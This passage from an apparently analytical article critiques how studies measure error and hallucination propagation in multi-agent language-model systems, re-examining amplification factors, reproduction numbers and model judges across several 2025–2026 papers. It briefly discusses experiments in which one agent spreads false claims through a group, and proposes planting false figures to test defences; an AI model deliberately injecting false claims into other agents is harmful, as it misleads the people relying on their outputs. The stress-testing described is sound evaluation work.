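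### When a false claim spreads

After the defence, the amplification factor is above 1, which means growth, but the reproduction number is below 1, which is supposed to mean decline. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects. Jamshidi's version is meant to count new adoptions per false claim. It adds up the probability that one agent adopts a claim from another, over all pairs of agents, and divides the total by the number of agents. The probability rises with the confidence of the agent making the claim and falls with the disagreement between the two agents.

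That formula doesn't depend on whether the claim is false, so agents that readily accept one another's correct answers would produce a high number too. The formula also has no term for how often agents drop a false claim they already hold.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes that term in a model that tracks one false claim through a group of agents. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. An agent that doesn't hold the claim has probability β of adopting it from each agent it reads that does. If it reads three such agents, the chance that it adopts the claim from none of them is (1 − β)³, so the chance that it adopts the claim is 1 − (1 − β)³.

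While few agents hold the claim, such overlaps are rare and the model simplifies to

holders next round ≈ (1 − δ + β·ρ) × holders now

Here ρ, the spectral radius, measures how densely the agents are connected. It is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix that records which agents read which. In a group of n agents who all read one another, ρ is n − 1. The claim spreads if the expression in brackets is greater than 1, that is, if β·ρ is greater than δ. The ratio β·ρ/δ is therefore a reproduction number with a threshold of 1.

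For a fully connected group, Jamshidi's number corresponds to β·ρ alone, the new adoptions per holder in one round, so it should be compared with δ, not 1. Suppose 100 agents in a very large group hold a false claim, and half of them drop it each round. At 0.81 new adoptions per holder, 81 others adopt it, so 131 agents hold it in the next round. The claim would die out only if more than 81% of its holders dropped it each round.

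Jamshidi's counts of false adoption are consistent with agents keeping the false claims they adopt. When one agent spread false claims in an undefended group, the false adoption rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 15.0% in the second, but the hallucination rate rose from 8.2% to 10.1%. If agents keep the claims they adopted earlier, the total number of false claims they hold can rise even as new adoptions fall.

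New errors can also push the amplification factor above 1. For example, a group might get 7% of its claims wrong in the first round. If each later round carries over 81% of the previous rate and new mistakes add 1.5 percentage points, the rate reaches 7.5% by the fifth round. That is a factor of 1.07, even though each existing error leads to less than one error in the next round. The reported 1.08 and 0.81 can therefore both be correct, but 0.81 is not evidence that hallucinations declined.

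The same problem affects the comparison between benchmarks. Without the defence, the reproduction number was 1.14 on TruthfulQA and 0.99 on TriviaQA, so by Jamshidi's threshold false claims spread on TruthfulQA and very slowly die out on TriviaQA. Yet the amplification factor on TriviaQA was 1.25. The overall reproduction number of 1.08 is an average of the two benchmark values, weighted by number of questions, so a different mix would change it.

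TruthfulQA may also make errors seem to spread more than they do, because agents that share a misconception can give the same wrong answer independently. Running the six agents without letting them read one another's answers would show how often this happens.

### Why the ratio fails when agents correct little

Including δ corrects the threshold, but the ratio becomes very large or undefined when the correction rate is close to zero. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. The table shows the fitted values for three arrangements, with ρ and the ratio calculated from them.

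| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ | β·ρ/δ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent linked to four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | undefined | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 59 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The outcomes are similar, but the ratios range from zero to undefined. The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors in the correction rate, δ. For the group in which all agents read one another's answers, a δ of 0.015 instead of 0.025 would raise the ratio from 59 to 99.

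We can infer little about hallucinations from these low correction rates, including how often agents would reject a false figure. A codeword with no meaning is neither true nor false, so an agent has no reason to correct it. The experiment tests whether the model describes how text spreads through a network, and the fitted curves follow the observed ones closely.

The ratio can also make a safer system look more dangerous. In another set of runs, Xie and colleagues filtered the messages in a group organised around one central agent. The filter cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the false claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But because the fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to zero, the ratio went from about 9 to undefined, as if spread in the filtered group were unlimited.

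Xie and colleagues therefore prefer the difference β·ρ − δ, which fell from 0.65 to 0.12. A positive difference still means growth, so the filter slowed the claim's spread but did not bring the group below the threshold. In the early stage of the model, the number of agents holding the claim would double about every 1.4 rounds without the filter and every six rounds with it. That delay may be enough to protect a group that stops after a few rounds.

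Neither the ratio nor the difference works for a one-way chain. No agent's output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the model's growth condition can never hold. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain, because a single pass from each agent to the next was enough. A false claim in a pipeline can likewise reach the reader without multiplying, as long as each agent passes it on.

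## Google's 17-fold error amplification figure and the task scores beside it

An amplification factor can also compare several agents with one. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that three agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and that adding a coordinating agent lowers the factor to 4.4. The task scores they published for the same systems show nothing close to a 17-fold rise in failures.

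The study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of five designs and one of six benchmarks. The benchmarks are Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst), BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across many web pages), Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars), PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft), SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

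In the single-agent design, one model works through the task in up to ten steps. In the independent design, three agents work separately and a program joins their outputs end to end, without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised design, an orchestrator divides the task among three sub-agents, cross-checks their results and can run up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid design works like the centralised one but also lets the sub-agents message each other.

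Suppose three agents each report the bakery's flour bill, and one writes £71,000 instead of £61,000. The independent design puts all three figures in the letter. An orchestrator that receives £61,000 twice and £71,000 once can detect the mismatch and query the £71,000.

### Two measures with the same name

Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor uses only final results:

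task-level factor = multi-agent failure rate ÷ single-agent failure rate

A value of 1.2 means the group fails on 20% more tasks than the single agent. Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which the paper describes as measuring "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures". The paper estimates them from the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in logs of the agents' work.

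The table compares the two, with the task-level factors calculated from the published success rates. These averages cover the first four benchmarks listed above, which supplied 180 of the 260 configurations.

| Design | Tasks solved | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
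| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Only the independent design falls in the range 1.1 to 1.3. The other three failed about as often as the single agent. The independent design is the worst on both factors, but the rest rank differently on each. Decentralised agents had the lowest failure rate of all five designs and the second-highest trace-level factor.

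### The ceiling on a ratio of failure rates

The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks. No system can fail on more than 100%, so another design's task failure rate can be at most 1.87 times as high (1 ÷ 0.534). A ratio of 17.2 would require the independent agents to fail on 918% of tasks, and the centralised design's 4.4 would require 235%.

A 17.2-fold rise in failures is possible only if the single agent fails less than 5.9% of the time. Its average failure rate was at least 37% on all six benchmarks. Even the highest score by any single agent on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench was only 80%, by Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified. That is a 20% failure rate, which can rise at most fivefold before reaching 100%.

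The same calculation for each benchmark gives the following task-level factors.

| Benchmark | Single-agent failure rate | Highest possible factor | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 65.1% | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 68.2% | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.6% | 1.53 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.8% | 2.09 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| PlanCraft | 43.2% | 2.31 | 1.92 | 1.66 |
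| Workbench | 37.1% | 2.70 | 1.19 | 1.02 |

Independent agents failed almost twice as often as a single agent on PlanCraft, while centralised agents failed little more than half as often as a single agent on Finance Agent. The trace-level factor cannot reflect differences between benchmarks because Kim and colleagues use one value per design for all of them. Independent agents get 17.2 on both PlanCraft and Finance Agent, even though they failed less often than the single agent on Finance Agent.

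The centralised design did worse than the independent one on Terminal-Bench, although it did better in the trace-level comparison. This is weak evidence, because each model attempted only 20 tasks per design and the uncertainty on a single model's score is about 20 percentage points either way.

The ceiling also makes it risky to compare ratios between benchmarks. The independent design raised the failure rate by 11 points on BrowseComp-Plus, from 68% to 79%, and by 7 points on Workbench, from 37% to 44%. Yet the ratio is slightly higher on Workbench (1.19 against 1.16) because the single agent failed less often there.

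A task-level factor above 1 doesn't show that errors spread between agents, either. Kim and colleagues looked at logs from PlanCraft to see why groups did badly. A single agent asked to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one sub-agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed an agent. The group used its limited budget on messages. Such a group can fail more often even if every upstream output is right, so the extra failures may count towards q, the failure rate after a right input.

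Dividing the work helped on Finance Agent. One sub-agent covered news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources in sequence often didn't search widely enough. Better coverage therefore probably explains much of the factor of 0.57, so the factor can't be used to measure how many errors the orchestrator stopped.

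### How far the token analysis explains 17.2

In their token analysis, Kim and colleagues label each token in the agents' reasoning as unique to one agent, shared by two or more, or contradictory, meaning it belongs to statements with opposed meanings. Contradictory tokens made up a median of 2.3% of the text in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones.

The paper doesn't give a formula for calculating an amplification factor from these labels, but it does give 95% confidence intervals of 14.3 to 20.1 for the independent design and 3.8 to 5.0 for the centralised one. A narrow interval suggests that sampling error is small, but it doesn't show what the researchers counted.

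The verbal definition, extra work from coordination failures, doesn't fit the results well. It should give the independent design the lowest value of the four, but that design has the highest. Independent agents exchange no messages, so they have no coordination that could fail. Kim and colleagues' breakdown of errors puts coordination failures at 0% for the independent design, 1.8% for the centralised, 3.2% for the decentralised and 12.4% for the hybrid. The independent design also adds the least work, taking 58% more turns than the single agent, while the centralised design took 285% more.

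Even if the amplification factor counts errors rather than work, it doesn't match the study's factual error rates, which changed far less. The three designs in which agents communicate averaged 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent (a ratio of about 0.77), and the independent design had 4.6% more (about 1.05). The centralised design therefore appears to multiply errors by 4.4 when measured by the amplification factor, but to reduce them when measured by the factual error rate.

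The breakdown by type of error doesn't explain the 17-fold figure either. Independent agents had rates of 16.8% for logical contradictions, 23.2% for numerical errors and 24.1% for omitted context, all within the ranges that Kim and colleagues give for the baseline. The lowest baseline rate for any of these types is 12.3%, so even a rise to 100% would be only about an eightfold increase.

The factor might instead compare how many tokens the designs spent on errors. With equal token budgets, a ratio of 17.2 is possible only if errors took up less than 6% of the single agent's tokens. Kim and colleagues don't report that share. It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. They say all designs had the same average number of reasoning tokens, but their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that centralised agents used about three times as many tokens as the single agent.

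Kim and colleagues' public code release, *ybkim95/agent-scaling* (2026), includes results for each task and a representative selection of logs. Recalculating the error amplification factor for the whole study would require all the logs.

### Testing the trace-level factor against task scores

If the trace-level factor measures harmful propagation, it should help predict which systems fail. Kim and colleagues' regression partly tests this. It predicts each configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general capability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and the trace-level factor.

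The error amplification factor's main effect on success was 0.014 (p = 0.658). If the factor had no relationship with success, an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up about two times in three. The estimate is also positive, which links higher factors with slightly more success, whereas a measure of harm would be expected to have a negative coefficient.

The regression also has an interaction term, which allows the factor's effect to depend on how well a single agent does. Its coefficient was −0.080 (p = 0.022), meaning that designs with high factors did relatively worse on tasks where the single agent was already good. The coefficient was still significant after the researchers accounted for similarities among configurations from the same benchmark (p = 0.030), but not after they corrected for testing 19 coefficients at once.

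The estimated interaction between error amplification and the number of tools changed considerably between two versions of the regression on the original 180 configurations. The earlier version gave −0.097 (p = 0.007), which would mean that amplification does more damage in systems with many tools. The later version gave −0.019 (p = 0.506).

Even a solid coefficient would be hard to interpret because the factor has only five values, one for each design, and so adds no information beyond the design's name. If systems with a factor of 17.2 do badly on some task, the regression cannot show whether the cause is spreading errors, the smaller number of steps each agent gets, or the way the program joins the three outputs. On a benchmark that expects one exact answer, for example, three answers pasted together might fail even when one of them is right.

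Kim and colleagues report that measured properties of coordination predict success better than the names of the designs do. Across 180 configurations, adding the coordination measures raised the cross-validated R², the share of variation that a model explains in data it was not fitted to, from 0.431 to 0.513. This gain doesn't validate the trace-level factor, because the researchers added several measures together and let them interact with properties of the task, which the simpler model did not allow for the design names. One of the added measures, efficiency, is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns, so it already contains the quantity that the regression is meant to predict.

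Results from newer models don't fit a single constant any better. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 solved 45% of tasks alone and 35% in the independent design, a task-level factor of 1.18. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 36% alone and 40% in the independent design, and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 34% and 36%, so both their factors were below 1.

Kim and colleagues accept that the two factors differ greatly in size and explain that they "capture complementary aspects of error dynamics". They present error amplification only as a directional pattern. Their firmest finding, which is based on task scores, is that extra agents help less once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks.

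The complementary reading is plausible for the centralised design. Its agents took almost four times as many turns as the single agent but solved about the same share of tasks, which could happen if they made many mistakes and spent the extra turns repairing them. An owner paying for those turns would want to know about the mistakes even though the final answers were no worse. This explanation doesn't work for independent agents, which cannot repair one another's mistakes and took relatively few extra turns.

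With separate values for each run, researchers could take one model, one design and one benchmark, and check whether runs with a higher trace-level factor fail more often. If those runs don't fail more often but use more tokens to reach the same success rate, the factor would be a useful measure of wasted work. If they neither fail more often nor use more tokens, it is hard to see what the factor adds.

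Planting false figures in a sub-agent's output would directly test the claim about propagation. In the independent design, nearly every planted figure should reach the final output, because the program copies everything. The proportion that reaches it in the centralised design would then show how well the orchestrator's checking catches errors, separately from the benefits of dividing the work.

### Reading 17.2 as an error probability

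Google's own summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), gives another meaning for error amplification: the rate at which one agent's mistake "propagates to the final result". That is the share of mistakes that survive, which cannot exceed 100%.

The study doesn't support using the 17-fold figure to predict how often tasks will fail. An engineer whose single agent fails on 5% of tasks might misread the figure to mean that three independent agents would fail on 86%. But the study's largest task-level factor for any benchmark is 1.92, and the single agent's average failure rate wasn't close to 5% on any of the benchmarks.

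The study's broader message, as InfoQ's *Google Explores Scaling Principles for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reported it to software developers, is that coordination between agents does not reliably improve results and can reduce performance. The task scores are enough to support that message without the 17-fold figure.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, goes further and compares the figure with a mathematical bound on failure probabilities. The bound concerns n agents that each do one part of a job. Each part is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the whole job fails if any part is wrong. Then

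probability that the job fails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p

Banu divides the probability that the whole job fails by p, the probability that a single agent fails at its part, and concludes that this amplification factor is at most n, the number of agents. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n·(1 − d). In Banu's example, three agents write code and each is wrong 10% of the time, so the job fails 27.1% of the time, a factor of 2.71. A reviewer that catches half of the errors lowers the failure rate to about 14.3% and the factor to 1.43.

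Banu then cites 17.2 and 4.4 as support. The paper attaches them to the definition of the task-level factor (the multi-agent error rate divided by the single-agent error rate), although they are trace-level values. Banu warns against treating them as estimates of n or d, and claims only that they are "qualitatively consistent" with the theorem because the independent design has the higher value.

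But both values exceed the limit set by the theorem. Kim and colleagues' independent and centralised designs each had three agents doing the work, so the factor should be at most 3. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. If the two figures were ratios of failure probabilities, they would be evidence that the theorem's assumptions were wrong for these systems.

The true task-level factors stay under the limit. With a failure probability of 53.4%, Banu's exact formula gives a factor of 1.68 for three agents, above the independent design's average of 1.18. This is only a loose check, because Banu divides by the chance that one agent fails at one part of the job, while Kim and colleagues divide by the chance that one agent fails at the whole task.

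If one agent wrote all three pieces of code in Banu's example, with the same 10% risk on each, it would also fail 27.1% of the time. Compared with that agent, the group of three has an amplification factor of 1. The factor of 2.71 comes from needing all three pieces to be right, so a designer could not lower it by giving them all to one agent.

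## Clinical and research agents: counting the false claims that are used again

An amplification factor doesn't show whether the errors at the end of a run are the same ones that appeared at the beginning. To find out, researchers have to track each false claim and check whether it reappears and whether later work depends on it. Two studies from 2026 use model judges to do this, one for medical consultations and one for agents that research questions on the web.

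### Medical cases with missing, late or conflicting information

*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical cases that develop over several turns of conversation. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can build on its own earlier mistakes, much as a later stage in a pipeline can build on the mistakes of an earlier stage.

The researchers turned 90 cases into 720 scenarios by writing eight versions of each. One version supplies all the information in order. The others omit key evidence such as a laboratory result, insert a statement that contradicts the rest of the case, delay some evidence until a later turn, or combine these changes.

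A separate model judges the replies. It receives the conversation, a reference answer and a record of which facts the scenario released at each turn. It lists the factual claims in every reply and marks a claim as a hallucination if the information released so far doesn't support it. Ding and colleagues use the judge's counts to calculate eight ratios in four groups.

| Group | What the judge counts | Out of |
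|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Invented numbers | All numerical claims |
| Initiation | Other unsupported facts | All factual claims |
| Propagation | Hallucinations that reappear in a later turn | All hallucinations introduced |
| Propagation | Hallucinations reused as premises | Opportunities for such reuse |
| Anchoring | Unsupported items in the final evidence | All items in the final evidence |
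| Anchoring | Critical evidence left out | Opportunities to use critical evidence |
| Contradiction | Hallucinations withdrawn or revised | Hallucinations that a contradiction exposed |
| Contradiction | New hallucinations that a contradiction prompted | All contradictions |

The two propagation ratios are

persistence ratio = hallucinations that reappear ÷ hallucinations introduced

cross-contamination ratio = reuses as a premise ÷ opportunities for reuse

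In a hypothetical consultation, a woman describes a fever and a cough. The model's first reply makes four unsupported claims: she smokes, she is allergic to penicillin, her white cell count is high, and her father had asthma. After her X-ray arrives, the second reply repeats the claims about smoking and the allergy, and advises against amoxicillin because of the allergy. Two of the four hallucinations reappear, so the persistence ratio is 50%. If the judge finds five points in the second reply where a hallucination could have served as a premise, and only the choice of antibiotic uses one, the cross-contamination ratio is 20%.

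The smoking and the allergy count equally towards persistence, but only the allergy changes the treatment, so cross-contamination is closer to what matters to the patient. It is also harder to measure, because its formula doesn't define what counts as an opportunity. A judge that found ten opportunities in the same reply would halve the ratio.

### Cases with nothing to count

If a model introduces no hallucinations in a case, its persistence ratio is zero divided by zero. Ding and colleagues leave such cases out of the average. Counting them as 0% would give a misleadingly low average to a model that rarely hallucinates but keeps every false claim it makes.

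One drawback of this rule is that each model's average covers a different set of cases. If a model hallucinates only in the hardest cases, its persistence is measured only on those. The averages can also rest on few cases. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 withdrew 100% of the hallucinations that a contradiction exposed when it had full information, and 0% when some evidence came late. The researchers inserted no contradictions in either condition, so there were probably only a handful of hallucinations to withdraw.

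### Results by model

Ding and colleagues report results for three models on each of three kinds of task: text only, text with images, and "agent" tasks such as planning care or using software tools. They found that omission and delay together disrupted the models most. The table compares that condition with full information. It also shows persistence when the scenario combines omission, delay and a contradiction.

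| Task and model | Persistence, full information | Persistence, omission + delay | Persistence, contradiction added | Cross-contamination, full information | Cross-contamination, omission + delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 20% | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| Text: Qwen3.7-Max | 19% | 30% | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Text: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Images: Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 35% | 25% | 6% | 20% |
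| Images: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 39% | 43% | 11% | 34% |
| Images: GPT-5.5 | 5% | 33% | 17% | 5% | 20% |
| Agent: Kimi K2.6 | 24% | 37% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Agent: Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 39% | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| Agent: Grok 4.20 | 25% | 37% | 47% | 27% | 19% |

When evidence was missing and late, persistence rose in all nine rows, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Cross-contamination rose in seven rows but fell in the other two, Kimi and Grok on agent tasks, so a model can repeat its false claims more often while relying on them less.

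Adding a contradiction lowered persistence in seven of the nine rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that an explicit conflict makes models more alert to uncertainty in the case. A downstream agent may also question a false figure more often if something else in its input contradicts it.

The researchers conclude that the risk comes mainly from hallucinations that persist and contaminate later reasoning, since models invented facts only slightly more often under stress. That holds for most rows, but for GPT-5.5 on image tasks, the share of unsupported facts rose from 5% to 12%. In that case, more false claims entered the conversation and more of them persisted.

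The design of the scenarios may also explain part of the rise in persistence. A claim can reappear only if there is a later turn, so spreading a case over more turns gives each claim more chances to reappear. Delaying evidence can also cause a correct guess to be counted as a hallucination. If the model infers a shadow on the lung before the scenario releases the X-ray, the judge should mark the claim as unsupported. The model may then repeat the claim after the X-ray has confirmed it, and the definition of persistence doesn't clearly exclude such cases.

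The final conclusions changed much less. Between full information and omission with delay, the share of unsupported items in the final evidence changed by at most four points in any row. Ding and colleagues call this stability superficial, because the reasoning behind the conclusions had deteriorated. It could also mean that the model repeated many claims without basing anything on them, as it did when it mentioned the woman's smoking twice. Every claim has the same weight in the ratios, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

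All of these figures depend on the judge. In a check on 440 answers, the benchmark's automatic scores agreed only modestly with human ratings (weighted kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). That check covered answer quality, so the accuracy of the propagation labels remains unknown.

### Splitting a research log into actions and claims

A deep research agent repeatedly plans searches, reads web pages and summarises what it finds, then writes a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six such agents on 100 questions they had selected or written to provoke hallucinations, so the resulting rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

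The researchers' software splits each plan into single actions, such as "search for the company's 2023 accounts", and each summary into single claims. It then checks each claim against the pages the agent retrieved. A claim that none of these pages support counts as fabricated. A claim counts as misattributed if the agent cited the wrong page but another retrieved page supports it.

A model then reviews each action alongside the user's question, the earlier actions and the relevant earlier findings. An action counts as propagated if it is reasonable in itself but builds on a hallucinated claim. For example, an agent researching the bakery chain might wrongly report that the chain has a shop in Leeds and then plan a search for that shop's rent.

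| Agent | Fabricated claims, share of all claims | Propagated actions, share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 1.14% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 0.58% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 0.21% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 1.76% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 0.92% |
| Grok | 15.1% | Not measurable |

The propagation figures are shares of all planned actions, so they don't measure the share of errors that spread. These two shares could differ greatly. The 20 runs that the researchers checked by hand averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims. At Gemini's rates, a run of that size would contain about 31 fabricated claims but fewer than two propagated actions.

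The measure counts only effects on the agent's plans, so the other fabrications may still have done harm. If the false claim about Leeds leads straight to a false sentence in the report, without changing any action, the propagation score stays the same.

### Chains of errors and the advantage of coming first

Zhan and colleagues also used a small language model to judge whether one hallucinated claim logically implied a later one, and they treated each such pair as a possible case of propagation. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. They call this pattern a "domino effect".

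The earlier of two errors tends to come early in a run whether or not it causes the later one. If errors were spread evenly over a run and linked in random pairs, the earlier error in a pair would fall in the first third 56% of the time, since 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56. The comparison is rough because the paper counts errors that start chains rather than pairs, but the paper's figure of just above 57% is little evidence that early errors are especially likely to spread.

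Testing for implication can also produce wrong links. "Flour cost £71,000" implies "flour cost more than £70,000", but an agent could have written both after misreading the same page twice. The test can miss real links too. The £71,000 figure alone doesn't imply that flour costs rose by 18%, because calculating the rise also requires the previous year's figure. If the 18% is wrong because the £71,000 was wrong, it would still look like a new error.

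### Logs rebuilt from what providers display

For the commercial agents, Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the logs from the web pages that users see. Grok's page doesn't display plans, so it has no propagation score. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce displayed enough detail for the researchers to trace chains of errors. Perplexity's low score of 0.21% may therefore partly reflect how little of its work is visible. If a provider displays only a summary of the agent's work, the summary may omit both a false claim and the search that followed from it.

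The labels had more human checking than those in the medical study. Two annotators independently reviewed the 20 runs, which contained about 8,800 claims and actions, and reached a kappa of 0.83. The researchers then revised the software over three rounds, and the share of reviewed items with a discrepancy fell from 71% to about 4%. They appear to have used the same 20 runs each time, so the share could be higher on new runs.

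As with CHARM's false alarms, even a low rate of labelling errors matters when true cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 actions are propagated, and the software finds all 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the others, about 20 of its 30 flags are wrong. The remaining discrepancies in the audit were minor and involved several kinds of label, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for propagation.

### How well judges find where an error began

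A judge must identify where an error began to tell whether it is new or inherited. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the logs of agents' runs and asked them to identify the step responsible for the wrong result. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the correct step in 41.1% of the 443 runs with hallucinations, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

The five commercial models averaged 35.7% overall but only 11.6% when the error involved tool use. The average for three models fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 the log one step at a time, instead of all at once, raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%.

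These results probably understate what judges can do on ordinary logs, because Liu and colleagues removed the runs on which four judge models agreed completely, leaving the difficult ones. Newer models may do better, and some propagation labels are easier to assign. For example, a judge only has to compare two texts to see that the second reply repeats the penicillin allergy.

Human annotators also disagreed about where hallucinations began. They initially agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, but on which step was responsible in only 77.9%. They resolved their disagreements through discussion.

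*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on the simpler task of recognising whether a hallucination was present. Its dataset, Trajel, contains 225 runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. In one run, a tool meant to detect anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the last agent reported anomalies.

The researchers trained three detectors, which scored between 0.599 and 0.689 on AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated example above a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. A general-purpose model acting as a judge did better, scoring 0.855 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. But flagging every run would have scored 0.812 on F1, because human reviewers found hallucinations in 68% of the runs. The judge's agreement with the reviewers, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.456.

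The judge was weakest on errors that depend on earlier steps. Among runs where both the judge and the reviewers found a hallucination, the reviewers identified 13 that referred to something that had never appeared earlier in the run. The judge recognised that type of error in three of them. It also recognised faulty inferences in only four of the 19 runs that had them.

Such mistakes can make a propagation count too low or too high. If a judge misses the penicillin allergy in the first reply but notices it in the second, it records a new hallucination instead of a persistent one. If two unrelated errors look alike, the judge may record propagation that never happened.

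### Separating repetition from causation

Even perfect labels would show only that a claim reappeared. Many patients with the woman's symptoms smoke, so the model might state in both replies that she does. It would then have made the second mistake even without the first, but the persistence ratio would still count the claim as persistent.

A control run can separate the two explanations. Researchers would delete only the statement about smoking from the first reply and have the model write the second reply again, perhaps 100 times. They would also generate 100 second replies with the statement left in, because a model's output varies between attempts. If 60 replies mention smoking when the statement is there and 45 when it isn't, the earlier statement accounts for about 15 of the 60, and the other 45 would probably have occurred anyway.

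Deleting the false claim, the reverse of planting an error, tests whether the model's own earlier words caused the repetition. Replacing the claim with the truth tests how much a repair would help, because a correction such as "she has never smoked" gives the model new information that could prevent the second mistake whatever its cause.

Liu and colleagues use a similar test to define the responsible step as the earliest one where correcting it and rerunning the remaining steps turns a wrong result into a right one. This test also needs a control. If rerunning the steps without any correction already gives the right answer 30% of the time, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the step was responsible. The annotators seem to have applied the definition by comparing the logs with worked solutions, without rerunning the agents.

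The control would be fairly easy to add to the medical benchmark. Its user messages are written in advance, so researchers could edit one of the model's replies and send the remaining messages again. Adding the control would be much harder for commercial research agents, whose workflow Zhan and colleagues describe as irreversible. Without a way to restart those agents from an edited log, researchers can see the order of the errors but can't tell how many of the later ones would have happened anyway.

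## When fixing one stage improves the whole pipeline

A designer who can rerun a pipeline can measure what a repair is worth. The quantity of interest is transfer, the fall in final errors that results from a fall in errors at one stage. The formula for the final error, q + e·(p − q), gives a first estimate of it. If a repair lowers the upstream error rate e by an amount d, and p and q stay the same, then

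fall in final error = d·(p − q)

The difference p − q is how much more often the pipeline fails when its second stage receives a wrong input than when it receives a right one. In pipeline A, whose second stage rarely corrects errors, the difference is 88 percentage points, so halving first-stage errors from 10% to 5% lowers the overall failure rate by 4.4 points. In pipeline B the difference is 28 points, so halving first-stage errors from 20% to 10% lowers the failure rate by only 2.8 points, even though it removes twice as many first-stage errors as in A.

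### Repairs that remove harmless errors

The estimate assumes that p stays the same after the repair. But p is an average over all wrong inputs, and some do far more harm than others.

In 1,000 runs of pipeline B, the first stage is wrong 200 times. The second stage corrects or drops 140 of those errors, and the other 60 lead to a wrong final output. In the 800 runs where the first stage is right, 16 final outputs (2%) are still wrong, which brings the total to 76. The table shows three repairs that each remove 100 of the 200 first-stage errors.

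| Errors that the repair removes | Wrong final outputs afterwards | Fall in final error |
|---|---|---|
| A random half (30 harmful, 70 harmless) | 48 | 2.8 points |
| 100 harmless ones | 78 | −0.2 points |
| All 60 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones | 18 | 5.8 points |

All three repairs halve the first stage's error rate, so we can't use that rate to distinguish them. Removing only harmless errors makes the pipeline's results slightly worse, because the 100 repaired runs previously always succeeded and now have the usual 2% risk of failure.

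A repair could easily remove mostly errors that a later stage would have caught anyway. If the bakery's extractor misplaces a decimal point and reports £6.1 million for flour, the analyst will probably notice. A better prompt for the extractor may prevent that kind of mistake most easily, while the plausible but wrong figure of £71,000 could still appear and go unnoticed.

The formula is more exact when it uses only the repaired runs. If the repair leaves all other runs unchanged, the final error falls by d·(p′ − q′), where p′ is the share of repaired runs that ended wrong before the repair and q′ is the share that still end wrong after it. The ordinary p and q approximate p′ and q′ using runs that the repair may not affect.

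### A pipeline where perfect input would remove about 5% of errors

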